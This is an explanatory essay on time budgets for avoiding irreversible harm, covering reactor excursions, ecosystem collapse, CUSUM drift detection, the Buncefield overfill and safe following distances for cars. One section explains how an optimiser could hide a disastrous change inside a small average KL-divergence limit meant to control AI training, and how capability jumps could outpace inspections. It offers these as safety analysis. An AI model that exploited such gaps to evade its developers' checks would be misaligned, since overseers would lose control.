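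Exponential growth has to stop eventually, but at SL-1 it stopped because the reactor was damaged. The first investigation attributed the end of the surge to steam forming in the core. A follow-up, General Electric's *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (1962), concluded that too little steam had formed in time, and that the surge probably ended mainly because fuel plates vaporised and burst. The expanding steam then drove the water above the core into the lid and lifted the vessel about nine feet.

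Past operation would have given no warning of such a rate, because SL-1 had run on and off for about three years under different conditions, normally with all five rods withdrawn together. According to What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster*, designers of later reactors put mechanisms in the rod drives to prevent fast withdrawal. A drive limited to 1 mm a second would take 23 seconds to move a rod those 2.3 cm. But it would protect only rods attached to it, and the crew at SL-1 was working on the drive at the time.

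### How ecosystem size affects the speed of collapse

Ecologists have no conservation law from which to calculate how fast a reef can turn into something else, so their estimates depend heavily on past cases. Cooper, Willcock and Dearing (2020), in *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems*, collected 42 observed shifts (25 marine, 13 freshwater and 4 on land). They compared the area affected by each shift with the time it took, measured from the first clear departure from the old trend to a new stable state.

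Larger systems took longer to shift, but the duration rose much less than proportionally with area. It increased roughly as the area to the power of 0.221, so an ecosystem ten times as large takes about 1.7 times as long to shift, and one a hundred times as large takes about 2.8 times as long. The estimate for an area the size of the Caribbean reefs, some 20,000 km², is 15 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 50. The estimate for the Amazon rainforest, which is about 275 times as large, is 49 years, with an interval of 10 to 260.

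Cooper and colleagues suggest that large ecosystems contain more stabilising feedbacks and more units that are partly separate from one another, which helps them resist change. Once a shift starts, however, the same structure can help it spread. A shared stress such as drought can hit many units at once, and each unit that fails can destabilise its neighbours. Centuries of apparent stability are therefore poor evidence that a collapse would be slow.

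The finding is fairly robust as a statement about averages. The ecologists randomly altered every duration by up to half in either direction and repeated this 5,000 times. Duration rose with area every time, but less than proportionally. Leaving out the Sahara, the most influential case, lowered the exponent to 0.19. Four of five computer models gave the same pattern. In the fifth, a model of how a language spreads through a network, duration grew faster than the number of people.

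It is much weaker as a bound on the rate of change. Area accounts for only about half of the variation in duration (on a logarithmic scale), so many systems shift faster than the line predicts, and the four cases on land provide little evidence for a forecast about a rainforest. The researchers also had to read some durations off graphs by eye. A cautious assessor would start from 10 years, the low end of the Amazon's interval, rather than the central estimate of 49. Even 10 years is not the time available to act, because it covers the whole collapse, and the last moment to act may come before the first visible change, as it did for the lake with the damaged shore.

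### Whether the world in general is slow enough

Ecologists can count collapses, but there is only one world to study as a whole. Theorists of learning agents disagree about whether an agent in it can learn about a danger before running into it.

Optimists argue that physical influences act locally and that the consequences of most actions fade with distance and time, often into heat. Small disturbances that do grow, as in the weather, soon become unpredictable and mostly merge into ordinary variation. When a small change has a large and predictable effect, as in a computer, someone has usually built and maintained the mechanism and therefore understands it. Small things also tend to resemble large ones, so people can learn about nations by studying cities. Optimists add that new genes have been evolving for billions of years, and none has yet destroyed all life.

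Sceptics answer that most species that ever lived have died out, and that foreseeable technologies could kill most or all of humanity. Avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought, and nobody can learn how to do it by trial and error.

The optimists accept that an agent cannot safely try everything, but think it can learn to avoid some dangers without testing them. People, for example, already know enough from smaller conflicts and from physics to avoid nuclear war. On this view, the world can be explored in stages. A weak agent explores one stage at little risk, and what it learns allows a stronger agent to explore the next. This works only if agents learn about a danger before they encounter it. The sceptics doubt that the world allows this, and they object to calling an agent safe because it would be safe in a world that did.

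Part of the disagreement is about what counts as permanent damage. Past extinctions are reassuring if the harm to avoid is the end of all life, since life carried on, but not if it is the extinction of a particular species. The evolutionary record is also a historical maximum with an added survivorship bias, because nobody would be here to study it if a gene had destroyed all life.

The reactor offers some support to both sides. As the optimists would expect, people had deliberately built the mechanism that turned a few centimetres of movement into 19 billion watts, and its designers understood it well, but three men still died. The large ecosystems are evidence against relying on effects to fade, since a failure in one part can cause the next to fail. The tendency of effects to dissipate may be a good reason to expect that a particular quantity has a rate bound, but it isn't enough to determine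 the value of that bound.

### Optimisers acting within a bound

Even the optimists assume that nobody is pushing hard in a harmful direction. Suppose a quantity can move by at most 1 cm per step and the margin is 1 m in either direction. If a coin toss decides the direction of each 1 cm step, the margin lasts 10,000 steps on average. An agent that always picks the same direction uses it up in 100. A time budget calculated from the 1 cm limit is correct in both cases because it already assumes the worst. But someone who relied on experience with random disturbances would expect to have a hundred times as long to react.

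The problem is harder when the bound applies to something other than the harm. One proposal for training AI systems would let each new version of a program differ only slightly from a version known to be safe. Developers can measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. The objection is that the average difference can be small even when the difference is large in the one place where it matters.

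Suppose a program meets 1,000 equally common situations, and opening a certain valve is disastrous in just one of them. The old version opens it with a probability of 0.001 in every situation, which its developers accept. A new version always opens the valve in the disastrous situation and otherwise behaves as before. Its divergence from the old version is ln 1000, or 6.9, in that situation but only 0.0069 on average. If random drift spread the same average divergence evenly, the probability would rise to about 0.0066 in every situation, and the program would cause a disaster in fewer than 1% of its encounters with the disastrous situation. An optimiser searching for the most damaging change within the same limit on average divergence could cause one every time.

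The best reply is to limit what a change can do instead of how different it looks. Developers can increase a program's autonomy, the stakes of its work and the time between inspections in small steps, each small enough that people could recover from the worst behaviour it permits. An optimiser may then find the most damaging option, but the damage is still reversible. As in the basic condition for the tank, the bound has to apply to the quantity that does the harm and hold in the worst case. A rod drive that cannot move faster than 1 mm a second restrains a saboteur as well as a careless operator, as long as neither can detach the rod.

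The reply works only if developers can tell in advance how much harm each step permits, which is difficult if abilities arrive suddenly. A program learning to multiply longer and longer numbers might memorise answers for a while and then find the general method, after which the length of the numbers would hardly matter. This example is conjecture, but if such a jump happened between two inspections, a small step in training would produce a large step in ability, and limiting the training would not have limited the danger.

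## Measuring often and accurately enough to notice in time

A time budget helps only if the agent notices that the quantity has started to move. The gauge on the invented tank was never wrong by more than 0.1 m, so the operator needed only a second reading to confirm an alarm. Many other quantities fluctuate by as much as the margin, or have measurement errors that large. An agent then needs many readings to tell a dangerous change from random variation, and collecting them uses up the time budget.

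### False alarms and delay

Suppose a quantity is normally 0 and does permanent damage at 1. Someone measures it once a day. The random errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two readings in three fall within 1 of the true value.

If the agent raises the alarm at any reading above 1, it will give a false alarm about every six days, and people will soon ignore the alarms. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 days, the agent has to set the threshold at 3.1, far beyond the point of damage. Even if the true value had already reached 1, a reading above 3.1 would come only about once in 55 days.

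Any alarm that responds to noisy readings will go off by mistake if it runs for long enough. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, explains that when the date of the change is unknown but not random, the probability of a false alarm is not well defined. Statisticians therefore measure the average time between false alarms instead, and look for the test with the shortest detection delay for a given average.

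### The CUSUM test

The standard answer is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which adds up weak evidence from many readings. It works as follows:

1. The agent describes how readings are distributed in normal conditions and how they would be distributed after the change. Here the average is 0 before and 1 after, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.
2. For each new reading, it computes the log-likelihood ratio. This is the natural logarithm of the reading's probability density after the change divided by its density in normal conditions. With these two distributions, the ratio is simply the reading minus 0.5.
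3. It adds the result to a running total, and sets the total to zero if it would otherwise be negative.
4. It raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold, h.

For example, readings of 0.4, −1.0, 0.9, 1.6, 0.2 and 2.1 give totals of 0, 0, 0.4, 1.5, 1.2 and 2.8. Without the reset to zero, a long quiet period would leave a large negative total, and the readings after a change would have to cancel it before the total could trigger the alarm.

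In normal conditions each reading lowers the total by 0.5 on average, so it stays near zero. After the change each reading raises it by 0.5 on average. With a threshold of 6.9, the alarm comes about 14 days after the change, compared with about 55 days for an alarm based on single readings.

The threshold of 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is enough to keep false alarms at least 1,000 readings apart on average. The American mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 how this choice limits the delay. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, recount, much of his early work on the subject came out of collaborations with a NASA laboratory. Lorden judged each test by its average delay in the worst case, meaning the worst possible date for the change and the worst possible run of readings before it. When false alarms are rare, the shortest delay that any test can achieve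 is approximately

> delay in readings ≈ ln(readings between false alarms) / D

CUSUM achieves this delay. Later work, summarised in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), showed that no other test has a shorter worst-case delay for any given limit on false alarms.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the previous section used to compare two versions of a program. Here it compares the readings after the change with those before, and equals the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading taken after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation of the formula: each such reading supplies D units of evidence on average, and the alarm needs ln(readings between false alarms) units in total. For a bell curve with standard deviation s whose average shifts by d,

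> D = d² / (2s²)

The table applies the formula to the invented quantity.

| Sudden shift | D | Delay, one false alarm in 1,000 days | Delay, one in 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 days | 74 days |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 days | 18 days |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 days | 4.6 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only a third, while a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. An agent can therefore keep false alarms rare, but small changes remain slow to detect at any threshold.

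The formula assumes that the agent knows both distributions. If the agent tunes the test for a shift of 1 and the actual shift is 0.3, each reading lowers the total by 0.2 on average even after the change. The alarm then goes off only after a chance run of high readings.

### Why slow drift is hard to notice

Dangers that develop slowly usually begin as a drift in some quantity. The first readings after the drift starts look almost the same as those before it, so they provide almost no evidence that anything has changed.

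An approximate calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the quantity drifts away from zero at a rate r, with n readings per unit of time. After a time t it has moved by r × t, so each reading supplies about (rt)² / (2s²) units of evidence. Adding up the evidence from the start of the drift to time T gives

> n × r² × T³ / (6s²)

The agent notices when this total reaches the threshold h, which happens after about

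> T ≈ (6 × s² × h / (n × r²))^(1/3)

With s = 1, one reading a day, h = 6.9 and a margin of 1, the results are as follows.

| Drift per day | Time to notice | Time the margin lasts | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 days | 10 days | None |
| 0.024 | 42 days | 42 days | None |
| 0.01 | 75 days | 100 days | 25 days |
| 0.001 | 346 days | 1,000 days | 654 days |

When the drift is 0.1 a day, the agent notices it six days after the damage. At 0.01 a day, the agent notices it 25 days before the damage and has to complete its whole reaction in that time. Slower drift helps, but the evidence also arrives more slowly, which offsets part of the gain. A tenfold slower drift makes the margin last ten times as long, but noticing it takes 4.6 times as long, so the margin lasts only about 2.2 times as long relative to the time needed to notice. Someone who assumed that noticing the slower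 drift would still take 16 days would expect to have 84 days to react instead of 25.

Taking more readings a day divides the delay only by the cube root of the increase. At a drift of 0.1 a day, taking eight readings a day instead of one cuts the time to notice from 16 days to 8. The real gain is slightly smaller because the threshold depends on the number of readings between false alarms, as *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* points out for its own alarm. At eight readings a day, one false alarm in 1,000 days means one in 8,000 readings, which raises the threshold to 9.0 and the time to notice to almost 9 days.

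This holds only if the errors are independent. If the error comes from a badly calibrated instrument, eight readings on the same day share it and are little better than one. A better instrument would then help more than extra readings. Halving the standard deviation is as good as taking four times as many independent readings.

The calculation is optimistic because it ignores chance variation in the evidence and assumes a test designed for this particular drift. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) explains why such a test is awkward to run. How far the quantity should have moved by today depends on when the drift began, so the agent has to reconsider each possible starting date instead of keeping a single running total. In practice, it considers only dates within a recent window.

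An agent that used the simple test for a shift of 1 would do worse against a slow drift. At 0.01 a day, the readings would not raise the total on average until day 50. If we again ignore chance variation, the alarm would come after about 87 days instead of 75, leaving 13 days to react.

### Warning signs from slower recovery

The calculation also assumes that the agent knows the margin. Ecologists often do not know where a lake's threshold lies, so they cannot tell from a change in its condition how close it is to collapse. They therefore look for *critical slowing down*, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small disturbances.

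In the equation used earlier for borrowed time, when the stress is an amount c below the threshold, the lake settles at x = −√c and a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of 2√c. A disturbance takes 2.5 years to shrink to about a third of its size when c is 0.04, 5 years when c is 0.01, and 10 years when c is 0.0025.

Weather constantly disturbs the lake, so nobody has to do it on purpose. If the lake recovers slowly, its condition this year resembles last year's more closely, and the effects of disturbances accumulate. The correlation between successive years, or *autocorrelation*, rises from 0.67 to 0.82 and then 0.90 in the three cases, and the variance doubles at each step.

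An observer needs a record of many recoveries to measure these changes reliably. A 30-year record covers 12 recovery times at the first level of stress but only three at the last, so the estimate is least certain when the lake is closest to the threshold.

Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, tested how a system's slowness affects these signs. They simulated four systems with tipping points: a harvested resource, the nutrients in a lake, a population that dies out when overharvested, and tree cover that depends on rainfall. They varied the speed of response from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, ran each setting 100 times and analysed the 2,500 data points before the transition. To check whether a rise in autocorrelation or standard deviation could be due to chance, they compared it with trends in artificial series that had the same overall variance but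 no approaching transition.

In all four systems, slower responses produced weaker warning signs, and more runs showed no significant rise. Every record had the same number of points, so the slower systems went through fewer recoveries in each one. Taking readings more often would not have helped. Van der Bolt and colleagues compare this to human balance. The body corrects its posture about three times a second, so a 30-second record covers many recoveries, and taking 1,000 readings a second adds nothing useful. For ice sheets and the deep ocean, even decades of measurements may not be enough.

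Van der Bolt and colleagues also found that the signs were harder to detect when the stress increased faster, even with the same number of data points. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, seem to contradict this. In their two simulated populations, faster harvesting gave stronger signs when they used only the last 240 points before each collapse, but slower harvesting gave stronger signs when they used the whole record, because those records were longer.

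The disagreement probably arises because the teams held different things constant. In a record of fixed length, a slow decline produces little change between the first and last measurements, so the trend is harder to detect. A manager with 20 years of data on a lake that may take a century to collapse has this problem. A slow approach to collapse gives stronger signs only if the measurements cover most of it.

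Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, analysed measurements from two neighbouring lakes in Michigan. In 2015, researchers fertilised one lake to cause an algal bloom and left the other alone. Sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes. After four weeks the researchers detected early warning signs and stopped adding fertiliser. When Batt and colleagues recalculated the autocorrelation for longer intervals between readings, they found a similar pattern, so the exact interval mattered little. However, the researchers had three advantages that few managers have together: they knew what was threatening the lake, had an untouched lake for comparison and could remove the cause in a day.

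### The test on real lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the warning methods on long records of plankton from nine lakes. They first classified each lake's history, separating critical transitions, in which a small increase in stress tips a system into another stable state, from other abrupt changes. They then checked whether each method could distinguish the records leading up to a critical transition from the others. The monthly records contained 97 to 342 points, far fewer than the 2,500 in the simulations by van der Bolt and colleagues.

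Most methods did no better than a coin toss. The best one, which combined several plankton records and added new data step by step, was right with a probability of 0.59 on monthly data and 0.71 on yearly data. Even the yearly figure had a 95% credible interval of 0.47 to 0.87, which includes chance. A common method that applies a moving window to one record was right with a probability of only 0.29 on yearly data. These results also favour the methods, because O'Brien and colleagues prepared the data in the way that gave each method its best results on the lakes with transitions.

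Detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates. On monthly data, one version of a machine-learning method recognised a critical transition 92% of the time, but recognised the absence of one only 20% of the time. At those rates, in a collection like the study's, with 44 series that had a transition and 242 that did not, the method would give about 234 warnings, of which about 40 would be correct. A warning would therefore raise the probability of a transition only from 15% to 17%, too little to justify any burdensome action.

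*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) criticised researchers for testing warning signs mainly on systems known to be approaching a transition, where a false alarm cannot occur. It found high error rates for common indicators, even under favourable assumptions. Results were better when two models were fitted to the data, one with an approaching transition and one without, and their fits compared, but this method requires a suitable model.

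The lake test does not refute the theory of critical slowing down. O'Brien and colleagues classified only some of the abrupt changes as critical transitions, and the theory does not predict warning signs for many of the others. They described this classification as a best guess, since observations alone cannot establish the mechanism. But a manager usually does not know whether a lake is heading for a critical transition, so the absence of warning signs is poor evidence that a slow system is safe.

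### A stuck gauge at Buncefield

The level of petrol in a tank is much easier to measure than the stability of a lake. At the Buncefield depot in 2005, the tank filled slowly and the limit was known exactly, but nobody noticed that the level had passed it. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (the two regulators responsible for major industrial hazards in England and Wales), explains why.

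Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at 18:50 on 10 December. The tank could hold six million litres and had an automatic gauge that displayed the level in the control room. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the display showed the same level while the tank kept filling. By 05:37 petrol was spilling out of vents in the roof. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed a white cloud of vapour and alerted the staff, one of whom pressed the fire alarm at 06:01. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because the firewater pump sparked as it started. More than 250,000 litres had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

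Two and a half hours passed between the gauge's failure and the overflow, which was enough time to stop the flow. The owner of another tank, described in the first section, allowed ten minutes for this. The supervisors usually relied on the gauge's three alarms, set at different levels, to know when to act. All three depended on the same stuck reading, so none could sound.

A separate switch near the top of the tank should have closed the valves automatically. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not explained this to the installers, who apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a routine test, the unpadlocked lever could stay in or fall into a position that disabled the switch.

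There had also been plenty of warning about the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. The supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called the contractor, but nobody found the cause. The supervisors did not enter these failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. With the switch disabled, this gauge was the site's only working protection against an overflow.

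Simply comparing the tank's level reading with the flow into it could have revealed the fault. The pipeline was delivering 550 m³ an hour, and later 900. Even at the lower rate, it would deliver about 1,400 m³ in two and a half hours, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity. A level reading that does not change while that much petrol arrives must be wrong, unless petrol is leaving the tank just as fast. But the supervisors had no direct display of the flow in that pipeline, and nobody had told them about the increase. They could also fully view only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack on the screen.

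The Competent Authority states that later versions of the gauge could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. According to a paper hosted by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the system at Buncefield already had such a function, but it was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 and the operators had not been using it properly. Either way, nothing compared the reading with the level the staff could have expected.

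### Correct readings that change nothing

The supervisors at Buncefield had a wrong reading, but an agent can also receive a correct reading and carry on as before. Detection delay lasts until the agent concludes that a change is happening, so an agent that does not update its view adds to the delay even if every sensor works.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied this in programs that use a language model to carry out household tasks in a simulated, text-only environment. Such a program might be told that a knife is on the table and then go looking for one. They collected 100 cases in which a program ignored what it had just observed. To find out what the program treated as true, they added a yes-or-no question, such as whether an object was in a box, to its record of events and measured how strongly the model favoured one answer. They then subtracted any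 preference for "yes" or "no" that the model showed when given the question without the record.

Before acting, the programs leaned only slightly towards either answer. After acting, but before receiving the result, they strongly favoured the wrong answer. The result then moved them a little towards the right answer, but on average they still favoured the wrong one. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. When they added a correct description of the situation to the record, the programs favoured the right answer and completed many more of the tasks. This suggests the programs could reason well enough once they had the right starting point. But the added description also repeated the result in plainer words, which may account for some of the improvement.

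In the proposed remedy, the program writes down what it expects to observe, compares this with what it does observe, and revises a written summary of the situation. Success rates rose by about 10 percentage points on average in programs trained to do this and by about 3 in programs that were only instructed to do it. Asking a program to reflect several times worked less well, although it used more text. The trained models had at most three billion parameters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger models.

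A working discrepancy alarm at Buncefield would also have compared an expectation with an observation. This comparison is less reliable when the observations are poor. Wang and colleagues warn that sparse or noisy feedback could make the program's updates unstable. In the example at the start of this section, an agent that fully believed each daily reading would raise a false alarm about every six days. Some resistance to a single reading is useful when readings are noisy, and CUSUM provides it by requiring a set amount of evidence before raising an alarm. In the simulated household, where a message about a knife is true, resistance only causes delay.

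### Checks on sensors and alarms

An assessor can begin by asking whether a second sensor would still work if the first failed. If two devices are each out of order 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are out of order at once 0.25% of the time, but if the same fault disables both, the figure can be as high as 5%. At Buncefield, the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same management failed to follow up problems with either. Independence therefore has to extend to the people who look after the sensors. It also helps if the devices work on different principles. Process Engineering's *Buncefield report targets level gauging systems* (2007) reports that the accident's investigators found several possible ways for mechanical gauges of this type to fail, and a second gauge of the same type could fail in all the same ways.

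When two sensors disagree, one is faulty, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third sensor or a calculation from a known flow can identify the faulty one. A limit on how fast the quantity can change provides another check, since a reading that changes faster than that must contain an error. In the Michigan experiment, each lake had two sensors of different makes. Researchers cleaned them daily, calibrated them weekly, and used each to fill gaps in the other's record.

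Alarms can fail without anyone noticing, so the interval between tests matters. Suppose an alarm breaks down once in ten years on average, and each test finds any fault, which staff repair at once. With yearly tests, a broken alarm goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the alarm is out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.4%. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, stresses that overfill protection consists of the device, the alarm and the response together. A test should therefore cover all three and end by confirming that the device is back in working order. Finding a fault also does not protect a tank that stays in use without a repair. Staff at Buncefield knew in early April 2004 that Tank 912's previous switch was broken, but nobody replaced it until July.

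Finally, the assessor should ask whether the sensor measures the quantity that matters. In the lake test, animal and plant plankton in the same lake could change in different ways, and O'Brien and colleagues advise managers to track several variables, including the likely causes of a shift. A convenient measurement may also lag behind the danger. In Contamin and Ellison's simulated lake, phosphorus from farming built up in the soil before it reached the water. A manager who samples only the water has to add that lag to the detection delay, even when sampling daily instead of yearly. Sampling the soil as well would reveal the build-up earlier.

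## Reacting in time

The operator of the hypothetical tank needed 36 minutes to shut the valve after confirming the alarm. To check or reduce that figure, an engineer has to split it into parts, because each part depends on different things.

### The parts of reaction time

The table shows one possible split.

| Part | What happens | Time | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The operator works out why the level is rising | 8 min | Time until the operator names the right cause in a drill |
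| Decision | The operator chooses a remedy | 4 min | Time until the operator states the choice in the same drill |
| Authorisation | A manager agrees to it | 6 min | Telephone logs, including nights and holidays |
| Action | The operator walks to the valve and starts to close it | 12 min | A timed walk |
| Effect | The valve closes and the inflow stops | 6 min | Records from a flow meter |

Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take over. Nobody can observe a diagnosis or a decision directly, so studies of these takeovers record outward signs. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists these signs, which include when the driver's eyes return to the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver intervenes. The *takeover time* is the time from the request to the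 intervention. Researchers usually count an intervention once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025).

Takeover time therefore leaves out the last part, the effect. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied what happens next in recordings of 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the driver-assistance system switched off. The usual measure of danger here is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Wang and Zhou estimated that half of these conflicts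 took more than about two seconds to resolve, and a quarter took more than five.

Light braking does not stop time to collision from falling. A driver 20 m behind another car and closing at 5 m/s has four seconds before a collision. That time keeps falling until the driver is slowing by more than 1.25 m/s² relative to the car ahead.

In an organisation, authorisation can take longer than everything else in the response. Suppose the manager answers within 2 minutes on nine calls out of ten and takes 40 minutes on the tenth. The average is just under 6 minutes, as in the table, but one alarm in ten could end in an overflow. The owner can remove this delay by authorising the operator in advance to close the valve. If the agent is a learning program, the action may include retraining it, which can take longer still.

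### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars that includes reaction time in a mathematical proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, and published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One rule sets the distance a car must keep so that it never rear-ends the car in front.

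The rule assumes the worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules expect of any car. The rear car keeps accelerating for its whole reaction time, t, and then brakes more gently than the front car. The smallest safe distance is

> v_r × t + ½ × a × t² + (v_r + a × t)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_min is the least braking it will apply, and b_max is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The table gives the result with both cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 m/s².

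| Term | Meaning | t = 0.5 s | t = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r × t | Travel at the initial speed during the reaction time | 12.5 m | 37.5 m |
| ½ × a × t² | Extra travel from accelerating | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| (v_r + a × t)² / (2 × b_min) | Rear car's braking distance | 67.6 m | 78.4 m |
| v_f² / (2 × b_max) | Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −39.1 m | −39.1 m |
| Safe distance | | 41 m | 79 m |

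One more second of reaction time adds 38 m. A car at 25 m/s covers 25 m of that in the extra second, and the other 13 m are needed because the rear car gains speed before it brakes. A car that reacted instantly would still need 23 m, because the formula assumes it brakes more gently than the car in front.

The first two terms correspond to the rate bound multiplied by the reaction time in the basic condition, and the third is committed change. The last term subtracts the distance the front car's inertia carries it before it stops, which is 39 m even under hard braking. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need a gap of 80 m with a reaction time of half a second.

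The proof that the rule works covers one dangerous episode at a time. While the distance is safe, no collision is possible. If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has t seconds to begin braking, and must then keep braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula allows exactly enough room for this response, so the episode ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the proof for this direction of travel with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step, and derived code from it for testing in simulation.

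### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. The rear car must also detect the front car, respond within t, accelerate no faster than a, and be able to brake at b_min.

Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. A rear car that reacts in half a second and keeps the prescribed 41 m is then almost 8 m short, and in the worst case hits the front car at about 32 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. Setting b_max very high would be safer, but cars would then have to keep too far apart for traffic to flow normally. The researchers argue that regulators should choose the values, because these determine what each driver may assume about the others.

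With cars 5 m long and the values in the table, a lane can carry about 1,940 cars an hour if they react in half a second and about 1,070 if they need a second and a half. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies the formula to aircraft spacing, notes that the rule formally assures safety but does not guarantee its effect on traffic flow. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the distances intentionally conservative and derives shorter ones from the vehicles' physical limits to generate difficult test scenarios.

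Other critics think the assumptions are too weak. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the criticism that the assumptions may be too simple for roads that self-driving cars share with other traffic. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the rule cannot protect a car whose sensors miss the vehicle ahead, and that rain and snow lengthen braking distances. If a wet road makes both cars brake half as hard, the safe distance for a half-second reaction time rises from 41 m to 70 m.

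The source of the values also matters. *SafeCast* (2025), a program that predicts traffic, uses a reaction time of 0.8 s on highways, which would require 52 m here. It infers the limits on acceleration and braking from past vehicle movements, partly to avoid excessive caution. Limits inferred this way may improve predictions, but they have the same weakness as a rate bound taken from the tank's records.

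*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Any delay in the connection becomes part of t. At a reaction time of half a second, each further tenth of a second adds 3.6 m.

### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s.

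Takeover times depended heavily on the conditions. Drivers took 1.33 s longer on average if they were holding a device such as a phone, and about 1 s less the second time they had to take over. In the few studies that compared kinds of takeover request, drivers responded 1.41 s sooner to a sound than to a purely visual signal.

Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time, averaging 2.25 s in urgent situations and 3.95 s in situations with little urgency. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its 19.79 s probably reflects how long the drivers chose to take more than how long they needed. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. A safety argument depends on ability, but an experiment without time pressure measures a mixture of the two.

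Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used real cars. Results from the road can differ a great deal. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported. They caution against applying simulator results directly to real driving. Ordinary drivers may not match these faster times, because the people who test automated cars may be watching the road more closely than someone reading a newspaper.

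### Why an average cannot support a guarantee

A time budget equal to the average takeover time would be too short for many drivers. Takeover times are also skewed, since most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) therefore advises designers to consider the range of times as well as the average.

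The range in Zhang and colleagues' collection understates the problem because it covers only averages. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang note that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers. Groups with a longer average also varied more, with a correlation of 0.82, so the averages give some indication of the spread.

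Much depends on the slowest drivers. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who were reading took 3.61 s on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 s. The table gives two estimates of how many such drivers would miss various deadlines. The first is based on a bell curve, and the second on a log-normal curve, which has the long tail typical of human response times.

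| Time budget | Too slow, bell curve | Too slow, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3.61 s (the average) | 50% | 41% |
| 7 s | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 s | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| 14 s | Practically none | 0.09% |

The two curves have the same average and standard deviation, and they give similar failure rates for a budget of 7 s. At 10 s, the rates differ by a factor of about 45. Estimates of failure rates below one in a thousand therefore depend mainly on the choice of curve.

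A small experiment cannot show which curve is right. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers without time pressure, who either monitored the car or read a newspaper. Their take-over times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 s, according to Wang and Zhou. Even if all 26 had responded within 10 s, up to 11% of all drivers could be slower than that, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one driver in a thousand is too slow would require testing about 3,000 drivers with no failures, and the result would apply only to the conditions of the test.

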